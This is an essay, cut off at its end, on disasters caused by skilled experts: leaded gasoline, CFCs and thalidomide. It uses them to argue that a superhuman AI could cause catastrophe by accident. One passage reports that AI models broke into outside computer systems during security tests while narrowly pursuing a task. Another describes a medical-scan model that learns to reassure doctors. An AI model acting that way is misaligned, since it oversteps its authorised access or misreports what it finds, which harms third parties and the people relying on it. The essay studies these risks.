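# Catastrophes caused by highly competent human experts and institutions

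## The argument and the disasters it rests on

An expert-made catastrophe is a very large harm that some of the most capable people or organizations in a field cause unintentionally. Chemists at General Motors put lead into gasoline, and the exhaust poisoned people all over the world for decades. Soviet engineers designed the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. Banks staffed by highly trained analysts built up the losses behind the 2008 financial crisis. Accident investigators, historians and sociologists have studied such cases in detail, mostly to learn how to prevent others.

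The same cases also come up in the debate over artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear that a superhuman AI, meaning one more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, could do enormous damage that nobody wanted. A common answer is that such a capable system would be too clever to make that kind of mistake. The human disasters are relevant to this answer because the people who caused them were also clever.

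### The objection

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker discusses familiar thought experiments about an AI that pursues its goal too literally. It floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, or turns everything, including people, into paper clips because it was told to make them. Pinker calls these stories self-refuting. They require designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require an AI "so brilliant" that it can rewire brains, "yet so imbecilic" that it wreaks havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. In his view, the ability to balance conflicting goals is intelligence itself, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* makes much the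 same objection, that on the face of it an AI intelligent enough to be unstoppable could not also hold a grotesquely wrong idea of what benevolence toward people involves.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument more on testing than on intelligence. They argue that organizations hand over consequential decisions only after a system has done well at less critical ones, and that a system without common sense would fail those earlier tests. If a robot sent to fetch paper clips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paper clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

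Without the examples, the argument from intelligence runs roughly like this:

1. Only a very capable agent could cause a catastrophe.
2. An agent that capable could foresee the catastrophe and avoid it.
3. So no agent able to cause a catastrophe would cause one by accident.

Nothing in these steps is specific to machines. "Agent" could as well stand for a chemist, a company or a ministry, which is why history bears on the matter at all. (Pinker himself is writing about AI and does not claim that human experts never cause disasters. But if the steps fail for people, anyone who accepts them for AI owes some account of the difference.)

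### The reply from history

The reply also fits into a few lines:

1. If competence guaranteed safety, the most capable people and organizations of their day would never have caused a catastrophe they did not intend.
2. Some of them did.
3. So competence does not guarantee safety.
4. At least some of the causes of those catastrophes could also operate in a superhuman AI.
5. So a superhuman AI could cause a catastrophe by accident.

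*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes this argument, starting with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It points out that NASA had the best scientists and engineers in the world and every reason to want that flight to succeed. It then discusses the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, and argues that AI looks worse by comparison, because nuclear engineers have accidents despite working from solid theory and stress-testing their components to the extreme, while AI developers lack any comparable understanding of what they build.

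Premises 1 and 2 entail line 3, and a single clear case is enough to establish premise 2. The disagreement is over premise 4, which the argument needs in order to apply to AI. The blog post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (2025) defends a similar premise, while a commenter on the post expects mistakes to disappear almost entirely above some extreme level of ability.

Even the part about people proves less than it may seem to. One disaster shows that an expert team can cause a catastrophe. It does not show that experts are as likely to cause one as a less able team would be in the same undertaking. Fifty disasters would not show this either, because a list of disasters leaves out the undertakings that went well. The reply therefore does not refute the plausible claim that competence makes catastrophe less likely. Pinker reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport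 accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, and he credits governments and engineers who learned from accident statistics. But that kind of learning works best on accidents that happen often, and it helps much less with a catastrophe that happens once.

More capable people also take on more dangerous work. The AI company Anthropic illustrates this with a mountaineering guide in the April 2026 system card (a report on testing and safety) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs. Suppose the experienced guide is a tenth as likely as the novice to lose a client on any given route, but leads climbs on routes that are thirty times as dangerous. The experienced guide's clients then die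 three times as often. Anthropic applied this reasoning to its own model, which it judged the best-aligned it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also thought likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them.

The same effect limits what critics of expertise can conclude from history. Only experts are allowed to build nuclear reactors, so most reactor accidents would involve experts even if expertise made each reactor much safer.

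### Skill, foresight and concern

Part of the trouble is that "competence" can mean at least three things. An agent may have *skill at the task*, so that it achieves its goal, *foresight*, so that it knows what else its actions will cause, and *concern for those harmed*, so that it takes the harm it foresees into account when it decides. People tend to confuse the three, perhaps because the professionals they trust usually have a fair amount of each.

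The objection holds only if the agent has skill, foresight and care. Causing a catastrophe takes only skill, and sometimes not much. The agent needs foresight to see the catastrophe coming, and even if it could avoid it, it would do so only if it cared.

Pinker's essay contains good reasons to doubt both of the added steps, though he offers them for other purposes. He argues that a brilliant AI need not want to dominate anyone, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something." That seems right, but being smart is also not the same as wanting people to be unharmed. An agent that balances conflicting goals superbly still balances only the goals it has. Pinker also argues against the picture of an omniscient AI, saying that a real intelligent system has to learn about the world one domain at a time, by testing explanations against reality. That also seems right, and it means that an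 agent can know how to do something before it knows how doing it will affect everyone else.

Pinker could answer that he expects engineers to design AI for multiple conditions, test it before use and keep adjusting it. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on the care of the machine's makers rather than on the machine's intelligence, which makes the record of human institutions directly relevant.

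Skill and concern don't always go together in business either. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against the hope that the most reckless AI companies will be too incompetent to pose a great threat. It cites Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Both were giants of their industries and still are. These two examples are enough to show that reckless companies aren't always incompetent, but the supplement's stronger claim, that cutting corners often gives a company an edge, would need a comparison with more careful rivals.

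### Misaligned and reckless AI

A *misaligned AI* pursues aims its developers or users did not want. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, attributes the problem to the system's objectives, which distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. For example, a program that reads medical scans might miss a tumor because the image is blurred, which is an ordinary error. But if the program has learned in training to give whatever reading reassures the doctor, it is misaligned, and a sharper image will not correct the problem.

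Carlsmith and many others worry mainly about a misaligned AI that seeks power over people because power is useful for almost any aim. A *reckless AI* is a misaligned AI that does not seek power but gives too little weight to the harm its actions may cause. Some developers already use the word. In its system card, Anthropic applies it loosely to cases where a model appears to ignore safety constraints that are explicit or common sense, without implying anything about the model's reasoning. Later in 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests, and described recklessness as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task." The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task. This is close to the sense intended here, and some human experts are reckless in a similar way.

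"Superhuman", by contrast, describes only ability, so we cannot infer from it whether an AI would also be reckless.

The word "accident" also needs care. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves it for harm caused by those who didn't realize the consequences of their actions, and distinguishes it from misalignment, where an AI knowingly acts against its developers' intent. A reckless agent doesn't fit either category well, since it may know of the danger without aiming at the harm. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* objects that the word excuses people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did know. That objection is also fair for many of the historical cases. Using "accident" for any harm that nobody aimed at, and treating what each person knew as a separate question, would address both problems.

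### Which disasters count, and how the experts failed

A disaster has to meet four conditions to count as an expert-made catastrophe:

- The people responsible had leading expertise, by the standards of their own time.
- They had adequate resources to do the work properly.
- They did not intend the harm.
- The damage was very large: hundreds of deaths or more, or lasting damage to a region, an economy or the atmosphere.

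Challenger, the favorite example in writing on AI safety, meets the first three conditions but, with seven deaths, not the last. The case is still useful because investigators documented in unusual detail how a very capable organization came to accept a danger, but it is poor evidence about how much damage such an organization can do.

The experts in these cases failed in different ways, and the differences affect what we should expect of an AI. In a *foresight failure*, the experts did not know that the harm would follow. In a *communication failure*, someone knew of the danger, but the decision-makers did not hear of it or were not convinced. In a *motivation failure*, the decision-makers knew of the danger but gave it too little weight.

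The cases that are hardest to classify fall between communication failure and motivation failure. If a manager hears a warning and honestly disbelieves it, communication has failed because the warning did not convince the person making the decision, whereas a manager who believes the warning and goes ahead anyway is a case of motivation failure. The two look nearly identical from the outside, and people with money at stake can easily come to disbelieve a warning sincerely. Many disasters also involve more than one kind of failure, by different people or decades apart.

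The date of the first serious warning is useful evidence. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) orders its fourteen case studies of known hazards by this date, though such dates are open to argument. The agency dates the warning about CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974, but concedes that some people see important missed clues before then. For leaded gasoline, Herbert Needleman and David Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (2013), point to the many experts who spoke up at a hearing in 1925. The first warning could also be dated to the earlier deaths of refinery workers from the additive, which *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (2022) treats as an early warning in their own right.

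| Case | Experts | Harm | First serious warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Chemists at General Motors and its partners | Lead poisoning worldwide, with millions of early deaths | 1925 |
| Cane toads in Australia | Entomologists of the Queensland sugar industry | Lasting losses among native predators | 1935 |
| Thalidomide | The drug company Chemie Grünenthal and its licensees | Severe malformations in about 10,000 children | 1961 (for birth defects) |
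| Aral Sea | Soviet water planners | Loss of most of an inland sea and its fisheries | 1964 |
| CFCs | Industrial chemists at General Motors and DuPont | Damage to the ozone layer | 1974 |
| Challenger | NASA and its contractors | Seven deaths | 1977 |
| Chernobyl | Soviet reactor designers and operators | Radioactive contamination across much of Europe | 1983 |
| 2008 financial crisis | Banks, rating agencies and regulators | A worldwide recession | 2005 |
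| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | 346 deaths | 2012 |

The date of the first warning is most informative when compared with the date of the damage. When doctors connected thalidomide with the children's injuries, most of the children it harmed had already been born or soon would be, so ignorance is a possible explanation. Leaded gasoline did most of its damage after 1925, by which time people had already raised the possibility of harm, so a lack of warning does not explain that later damage.

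## Slow harm outside the measured goal: leaded gasoline and CFCs

The engineer Thomas Midgley Jr. led the research at General Motors (GM) that produced both leaded gasoline and CFCs. Each product worked very well for the problem GM had given him, but caused damage that he and his colleagues were not measuring.

Engineers usually judge a design by quantities they can test in a laboratory, such as how hard an engine can compress its fuel or whether a refrigerant catches fire. A quantity like this is a *proxy* when people pursue it in place of what they actually want. Nobody wanted a smoother engine at the price of their children's health, but a test engine gives readings only about engines. If a harm doesn't show up in the test, choosing the option with the best score does nothing to avoid it, and a more skilled engineer simply finds an option with a better score. (Some researchers expect similar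 trouble from AI systems that pursue proxies.)

In most industries, customer complaints reveal problems that tests miss. If a company sells bad brakes, its customers crash and it soon hears about it. But customers can't complain about harm that appears decades later or is too small for any one victim to notice, and a company has less reason to listen when the victims aren't its customers. The harm from lead in car exhaust had all three features.

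### An additive for engine knock

A gasoline engine knocks when part of the fuel and air explodes by itself before the flame from the spark plug reaches it. Knocking wastes power and can wreck the engine. Compressing the mixture more extracts more work from each gallon but also makes knocking worse, so car makers of the 1910s had to settle for weak, inefficient engines.

Midgley started on the problem in 1916 under Charles Kettering, who later ran GM's research. His team tried one substance after another in a test engine and measured the knock. Iodine helped but was expensive and corrosive. Aniline helped too, and compounds of selenium and tellurium worked better but stank. In December 1921 the team tried tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, and found that less than a teaspoon per gallon stopped the knocking.

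They already knew of an alternative, ethanol, which also suppresses knock. Midgley had worked on blends of alcohol and gasoline himself. But a blend needed perhaps a tenth of its volume in alcohol or more, supplies on that scale did not exist, and the mixture could separate if water got in. Anyone could make ethanol, whereas GM could patent the use of tetraethyl lead and collect money on every gallon. Historians disagree about how much the patent mattered, but lead came out ahead on both cost and profit, and neither calculation took exhaust fumes into account.

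### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell it as "Ethyl", a name that left out the word "lead". By then, Midgley had taken time off to recover from lead poisoning.

The concentrated additive, which passes through the skin and damages the brain, was far more dangerous than the fuel. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after hallucinations and convulsions, and dozens more fell ill. Other workers died before and after that at a GM site in Dayton and a DuPont plant, bringing the total to more than a dozen in about two years. Midgley responded by washing his hands in the liquid in front of reporters and breathing its vapor for about a minute. This was a poor test of the danger to workers, who had been exposed for weeks, and it showed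 nothing about what small doses would do to a child over ten years.

Several cities and states banned leaded gasoline, Ethyl suspended sales, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference. Ethyl and its supporters argued that the country needed the fuel and that nobody had shown that it harmed the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted, largely correctly, that lead poisoning would spread so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed.

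The Surgeon General then appointed a committee, which had a few months to investigate. Its investigators examined about 250 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, only some of whom had used leaded fuel. They found no clear poisoning from the fuel, and in January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban. But the members also wrote that longer experience might show slow, less obvious disease even from the small amounts of lead they had detected. They asked for further study at public expense, which the government never funded.

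### Kehoe's rule and Patterson's measurements

The research passed to the industry instead. Robert Kehoe, a young toxicologist whom GM had hired to look into the deaths, became Ethyl's medical adviser and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati funded largely by the lead and fuel companies. He dominated the field in the United States until the 1960s. He argued that sales should continue until someone demonstrated actual harm, a position that resembled ordinary scientific caution and that critics later named the Kehoe rule. It left critics to produce evidence that only a large and expensive study could supply, while the companies decided which studies to fund.

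Kehoe had no comparison group that had escaped exposure to lead. He found lead in people who did not work with it, including villagers in rural Mexico, and concluded that a certain amount was natural and that the body could cope with it. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery. His evidence showed that lead in the body was common, and he took this to mean that it was harmless. He also held that poisoning did not occur below a blood level of about 80 micrograms per deciliter (µg/dL), more than twenty times the level at which US health authorities now act.

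The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was measuring traces of lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but his samples kept picking up far more lead from the air, the glassware and his own skin. He built one of the first ultraclean laboratories to prevent this contamination, which then let him measure how much lead the environment had contained before industry. In a 1965 paper, he argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount in their bodies. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it, apparently expecting other specialists to refute it. Patterson's team later found a steep rise in lead in Greenland snow that had fallen since about 1940.

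If anything, Patterson was too cautious. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts preindustrial blood lead at 0.016 µg/dL. American children averaged 13.7 µg/dL in 1976, according to *Diabetes and Exposure to Environmental Lead (Pb)*. That is more than 800 times the preindustrial estimate. Estimates of the natural level vary several-fold, but the 1976 average was more than 100 times even the higher ones.

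### The phase-out

Some of the delay in recognizing the harm came from outside industry. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recalls that in the early 1970s many public health experts were skeptical of acting on gasoline. The poisoned children whom doctors saw had usually eaten paint, and had blood lead levels of 60 to 80 µg/dL or higher. Experts worried that a campaign against gasoline would take money and attention away from old housing. They had no stake in Ethyl's profits, but they too relied on the cases they could see. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, the first convincing evidence that fairly low exposure reduces IQ came in 1979.

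The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its first health-based limits on lead in gasoline in 1973. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of harm, which in effect reversed Kehoe's rule. Another reason for the move away from leaded gasoline, unrelated to lead's effect on children's brains, was that lead ruins the catalyst in catalytic converters, which car makers were fitting to meet new limits on smog.

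Children's blood lead fell quickly as countries phased out leaded gasoline. The average in American children dropped from 13.7 to 3.2 µg/dL by 1994. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that in Shanghai, which started its phase-out in 1997, the share of children above 10 µg/dL fell from 57.8 percent to 25.7 percent within a year. Such a quick fall is good evidence that gasoline had been the main source. China banned the fuel nationwide in 2000, and governments agreed on a worldwide phase-out at a summit in 2002. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021. Some light aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

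### Estimates of the damage

The most detailed estimate for one country comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They used blood tests that a national health survey had taken from 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. No representative tests exist for earlier years, so they estimated blood lead back to 1940 from the consumption of leaded gasoline, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They then converted blood lead into lost IQ with figures from a pooled analysis of children in several countries.

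Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average. More than 170 million people had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL as young children.

The worst-hit group was born before 1976, so its estimated IQ loss is based on predicted blood lead levels, not measured ones. The prediction assumes that a given amount of leaded gasoline had the same effect in 1950 as in 1980, although lead had built up in city soil in between. McFarland and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that blood lead rose and fell with leaded gasoline use in much the same way across countries that phased it out at different times. The total also includes harm from lead in paint and pipes, because blood tests measure lead from all sources. Gasoline was the dominant source for most of the period, so 824 million IQ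 points is probably a fair but inexact estimate of the harm it caused.

Doctors missed the harm partly because the average IQ loss was small. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a child who has lost three looks like any other child. A researcher would need about 400 exposed and 400 unexposed children to detect a three-point difference reliably, even if the groups were otherwise identical. By the late 1970s hardly any young American children were unexposed, since 99.8 percent had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL.

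Estimates of deaths are much less certain. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank estimated in 2023 that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from cardiovascular disease in 2019 and the loss of 765 million IQ points among children under five (Gotkine, 2023, *Lead Exposure Poses Considerable Global Health, Economic Burden*). They calculated the deaths from each country's estimated blood lead levels, using a statistical relationship between blood lead and cardiovascular death. The Global Burden of Disease project used the same blood data but estimated about 850,000 deaths. According to the public radio station WYSO (2023), the estimates differ because the project counted only deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure, while Larsen and Sánchez-Triana think lead does most of its damage to the heart and arteries in other ways.

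They may be right, but the evidence that lead itself causes all these deaths is weak. People with more lead in their blood also tend to differ in other ways that affect their health. A review by the Center for Global Development found only two studies of heart disease or death in old age that used something close to a natural experiment. One compared places near race tracks where cars had burned leaded fuel. The blood data are also weak because many countries have no measurements, according to MDedge.

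Both estimates cover lead from all sources, not just gasoline. By 2019 nearly every country had stopped selling leaded fuel for cars, and people were exposed to lead from cookware, paint, spices and battery recycling. Larsen told AFP (2023) that researchers were "still a little in the dark" about how much each source contributes. Even so, modest assumptions put the total death toll from leaded gasoline in the millions. If it accounted for a tenth of the lower estimate in a typical year, it killed 85,000 people a year, or about a million every twelve years, and it was on sale for almost a century.

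Some of the harm from lead may still be appearing. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites a conference abstract that links airborne lead in the United States between 1960 and 1974, when levels peaked, to memory problems half a century later. An abstract is weak evidence, but such a delay would be consistent with what else is known about lead.

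### Why CFCs looked safe

In 1928 Kettering asked Midgley to find a nontoxic, nonflammable refrigerant for Frigidaire, which GM owned. Refrigerators then ran on ammonia, sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride, all of them toxic and some flammable, and leaks had killed people in their homes. Midgley's small team soon settled on dichlorodifluoromethane, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) that a Belgian chemist, Frédéric Swarts, had made decades earlier. In 1930 Midgley inhaled some in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it.

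This time the demonstration was honest about what it tested. CFCs are safe to breathe in small amounts, and they surely saved lives by replacing the older gases. GM and DuPont sold them under the name Freon, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids.

CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. GM wanted that stability, but it also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. They don't dissolve in rain or break down in ordinary sunlight, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

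### How one chlorine atom destroys many ozone molecules

High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light is strong enough to break a CFC molecule and free a chlorine atom:

- CF₂Cl₂ + ultraviolet light → CF₂Cl + Cl

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

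Adding the last two lines together, the chlorine cancels out:

- O₃ + O → 2 O₂

The reactions use up an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom that could have formed another, but the chlorine atom is a catalyst, so it remains and can react again. By common estimates, a single chlorine atom can destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound. This is how a gas present at less than one part per billion can thin the ozone layer worldwide.

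Over Antarctica a second cycle does most of the damage. In the extreme cold of the polar winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on their surfaces turn the stable chlorine compounds back into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, chlorine monoxide builds up until its molecules start reacting with each other:

- ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
- Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂
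- 2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

The net reaction turns two ozone molecules into three of ordinary oxygen. This cycle needs no free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower polar stratosphere, so it can destroy nearly all the ozone at some altitudes within weeks.

### From theory to treaty

For more than forty years nobody knew of a problem with CFCs. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock sailed toward Antarctica with a detector he had invented and found traces of a CFC everywhere he looked. He thought them harmless. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what would become of the gas. In June 1974 they published their prediction that it would break up in the stratosphere and that its chlorine would destroy ozone.

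Manufacturers disputed the theory, although DuPont promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a danger to health. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Concern eased in the early 1980s, when improved models lowered the predicted ozone loss to a few percent, far in the future.

The models underestimated ozone loss because the modelers did not know about the reactions on polar clouds. In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by roughly 40 percent in about a decade. A NASA satellite had been recording the same losses, but its data-processing software flagged such low readings as possible errors, and the British team published first.

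Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had finished proving that chlorine caused the ozone hole. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out. Every country has since ratified the treaty. The UN's Ozone Secretariat puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 percent.

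### The state of the ozone layer

The official 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) describes the 2025 hole as one of the weakest since the early 1990s, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. The US agency NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole to an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole, and reports that it could have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels. NOAA scientists still expect recovery later this century.

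The treaty's designers made an error similar to Midgley's. They placed no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as ingredients for other products, because they assumed that only about 0.5 percent would leak and that this use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the use instead grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimate the leakage at 3.6 percent, enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs, do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to reduce them as well.

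### What the experts could have known

The inventors of CFCs have a much better excuse than the inventors of leaded gasoline. In 1928 no one had published a chemical theory of how the ozone layer forms, let alone how chlorine might destroy it, and no instrument could have detected traces of CFCs in the air. A better chemist than Midgley might have asked where such a stable gas would end up, but he would have had to found a new branch of science to answer the question. Until 1974, the failure was almost entirely one of foresight.

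The experts knew much more about the dangers of lead than about those of CFCs. Physicians had known for centuries that lead is a poison, so the only open question was whether small doses did harm over a long time. The committee of 1926 identified this question and asked for the research that could answer it. Companies with a financial interest in the answer then paid for most of the research for the next forty years. Kehoe was right that the experts lacked proof, but this was partly because of who had chosen what to study. Lead is therefore hard to classify as only a foresight failure, because a motivation failure caused some of the ignorance. It is hard to tell how much of that ignorance was sincere.

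Governments responded faster to CFCs than to leaded gasoline. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Rowland and Molina's paper, while the first American health limits on leaded gasoline came forty-eight years after the Surgeon General's conference. This is probably partly because the ozone hole could be seen on a satellite map, whereas lost IQ points showed up only in statistics. A handful of companies also made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes. And most of the scientists who studied the stratosphere did not work for those companies, so DuPont could dispute their findings but had no control over whether the research was done.

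## Harm that trials were not built to detect: thalidomide and later medicines

GM sold leaded gasoline and CFCs without any long-term study of their effects on the public. Drug companies now test every new drug in animals and clinical trials, partly to look for harm, and regulators check the results. A harmful drug can still get through, because a trial gives evidence only about the outcomes its investigators measure, in the kind of people they enroll, for as long as they follow them. If the harm is rare, even a well-designed trial may have too few patients to include a single case.

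### What Grünenthal tested

Thalidomide was a sedative made by the West German company Chemie Grünenthal. In 1956 three of the company's researchers reported that the drug calmed mice and was almost impossible to overdose on. Doses above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did not kill the mice, whereas 300 milligrams of phenobarbital, a common sedative, killed half of them. Mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits also seemed to tolerate smaller doses for 30 days. People at the time often died from overdoses of sleeping pills, so a sedative that seemed so hard to overdose on looked like an advance. Grünenthal launched it in late 1957 as a harmless drug, and doctors soon found that it also relieved morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries, according to Vargesson's *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (2015).

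In the mouse study, the researchers never measured how much of the drug reached the blood, a serious flaw that Botting explains in *The History of Thalidomide* (2002). Thalidomide hardly dissolves in water, so the mice may have survived because they absorbed so little of it. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British licensee Distillers, raised this possibility in print in 1960. He later found that finely ground thalidomide in sugar solution, the form Grünenthal had begun selling for children, was highly toxic to mice. The clinical report that appeared alongside the mouse study was no better. It covered 300 patients but had no placebo group and did not say how long anyone had taken the drug.

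Nobody gave thalidomide to a pregnant animal before it went on sale. Grünenthal still maintains that it met the standards of the 1950s, and its chief executive repeated the claim when he apologized to the victims in 2012, according to RAPS's *After 50 years victims finally receive apology*. Botting disagrees, and has a good counterexample. A 1954 study of the tranquilizer meprobamate followed rats for 15 months, mated them and examined their young. (Botting is defending animal experiments against critics who cite thalidomide as proof that they don't work, but the counterexample stands regardless.)

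A similar study of thalidomide might not have revealed that it caused deformities. Mice are fairly insensitive to the drug, and in rats it kills embryos more often than it deforms them. A rat study might have shown nothing worse than small litters, which a team might have ignored unless it was careful. A rabbit study would have shown the deformities more clearly. Somers dosed pregnant rabbits only after the drug's withdrawal, and took about five months to publish the finding that their young had shortened front legs.

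### Nerve damage, then birth defects

The first warnings concerned adults. From April 1959, doctors and pharmacists told Grünenthal's representatives about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. That October a neurologist named Voss asked the company whether the drug could damage nerves, and it replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice." By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases. The nerve damage showed that the drug was not harmless, although it did not imply that the drug caused birth defects. Grünenthal had evidence of harm about two years before it conceded that the drug was not harmless, a delay that was at best a communication failure inside the company.

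The first known child with thalidomide injuries was born in December 1956. The father worked for Grünenthal and had brought samples home for his wife. Doctors took almost five more years to make the connection, and incompetence had little to do with the delay. Thalidomide harms the embryo only between about the 20th and 36th day after conception, so many women who took it had healthy babies, which made the drug seem safe. Other women took it unknowingly in mixtures whose labels did not name it. In August 1961, a German pediatrician, Weicker, noticed that 5 of 20 mothers of affected children had taken thalidomide, but he stopped suspecting the drug because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used it widely and had no such births.

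William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered three babies with similarly malformed limbs within five weeks in May and June 1961. Thalidomide was the only drug their mothers had received. His hospital stopped using it, but he could not persuade a professor of pharmacology to pay for an animal study. In Germany, the pediatrician Widukind Lenz independently concluded that thalidomide was causing malformations and wrote to its manufacturer, Grünenthal, on 16 November. The company withdrew the drug later that month, after newspapers reported the story.

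McBride reported severe malformations in almost 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide while pregnant, against about 1.5 percent normally. If the true risk was anywhere near that, even a small trial could have detected the harm if it had included pregnant women. At a risk of one in five, the chance that 14 exposed pregnancies all turn out normal is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4 percent. Without pregnant women, even a trial with 30,000 patients would have missed the harm. Tests on a few litters of rabbits would probably have revealed it.

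Jan Vandenbroucke, in the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide* (2003), argues that thalidomide's harm was discovered because the defect was so striking and so rare. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found the new malformations in 0.17 percent of newborns in Hamburg, with no rise in other kinds. If thalidomide had instead caused the same number of extra cases of ordinary birth defects, the overall rate would have risen from roughly 1.5 to 1.7 percent, and no doctor on a maternity ward would have noticed.

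Vargesson estimates that thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children and that as many as 40 percent of the severely affected died in infancy. Nobody knows how many miscarriages it caused.

### Kelsey's refusal and the laws that followed

The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. Under a 1938 law, approval was automatic unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 60 days. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had worked there for a month.

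Kelsey found testimonials where there should have been data, and sent the application back. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage, which Merrell had not told her about. While working on malaria drugs during the war, she had learned that a fetus can react to a drug differently from an adult, so she asked for proof that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Merrell had none. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* quotes her reply to the company: "The burden of proof that the drug is safe ... lies with the applicant." Kehoe had applied the opposite rule to lead. Merrell complained to her superior and kept pressing her until the news from Europe ended the dispute.

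Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide caused birth defects. She could keep it off the market because the law let her reject an application for lack of evidence of safety, and the same policy would have delayed a safe and useful drug for just as long. Her refusal also did not cover the free "investigational" samples that Merrell had already given to more than 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to an estimated 20,000 patients. The FDA later identified 17 affected children in the United States, and the mothers of some of them had taken Merrell's tablets.

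In October 1962 Congress required companies to obtain the FDA's approval before selling a drug, and to show through controlled studies that it was both safe and effective. Britain, which had no such system, set up a Committee on the Safety of Drugs in 1963. The committee expected companies to test new drugs on pregnant animals of two species, one of them the rabbit. Regulators also set up ways for doctors to report suspected side effects of drugs already on sale. These measures made another disaster like thalidomide much less likely. But once companies had to prove that a drug worked, they and the regulators had to agree on what counted as working.

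### Suppressing heartbeats and losing patients

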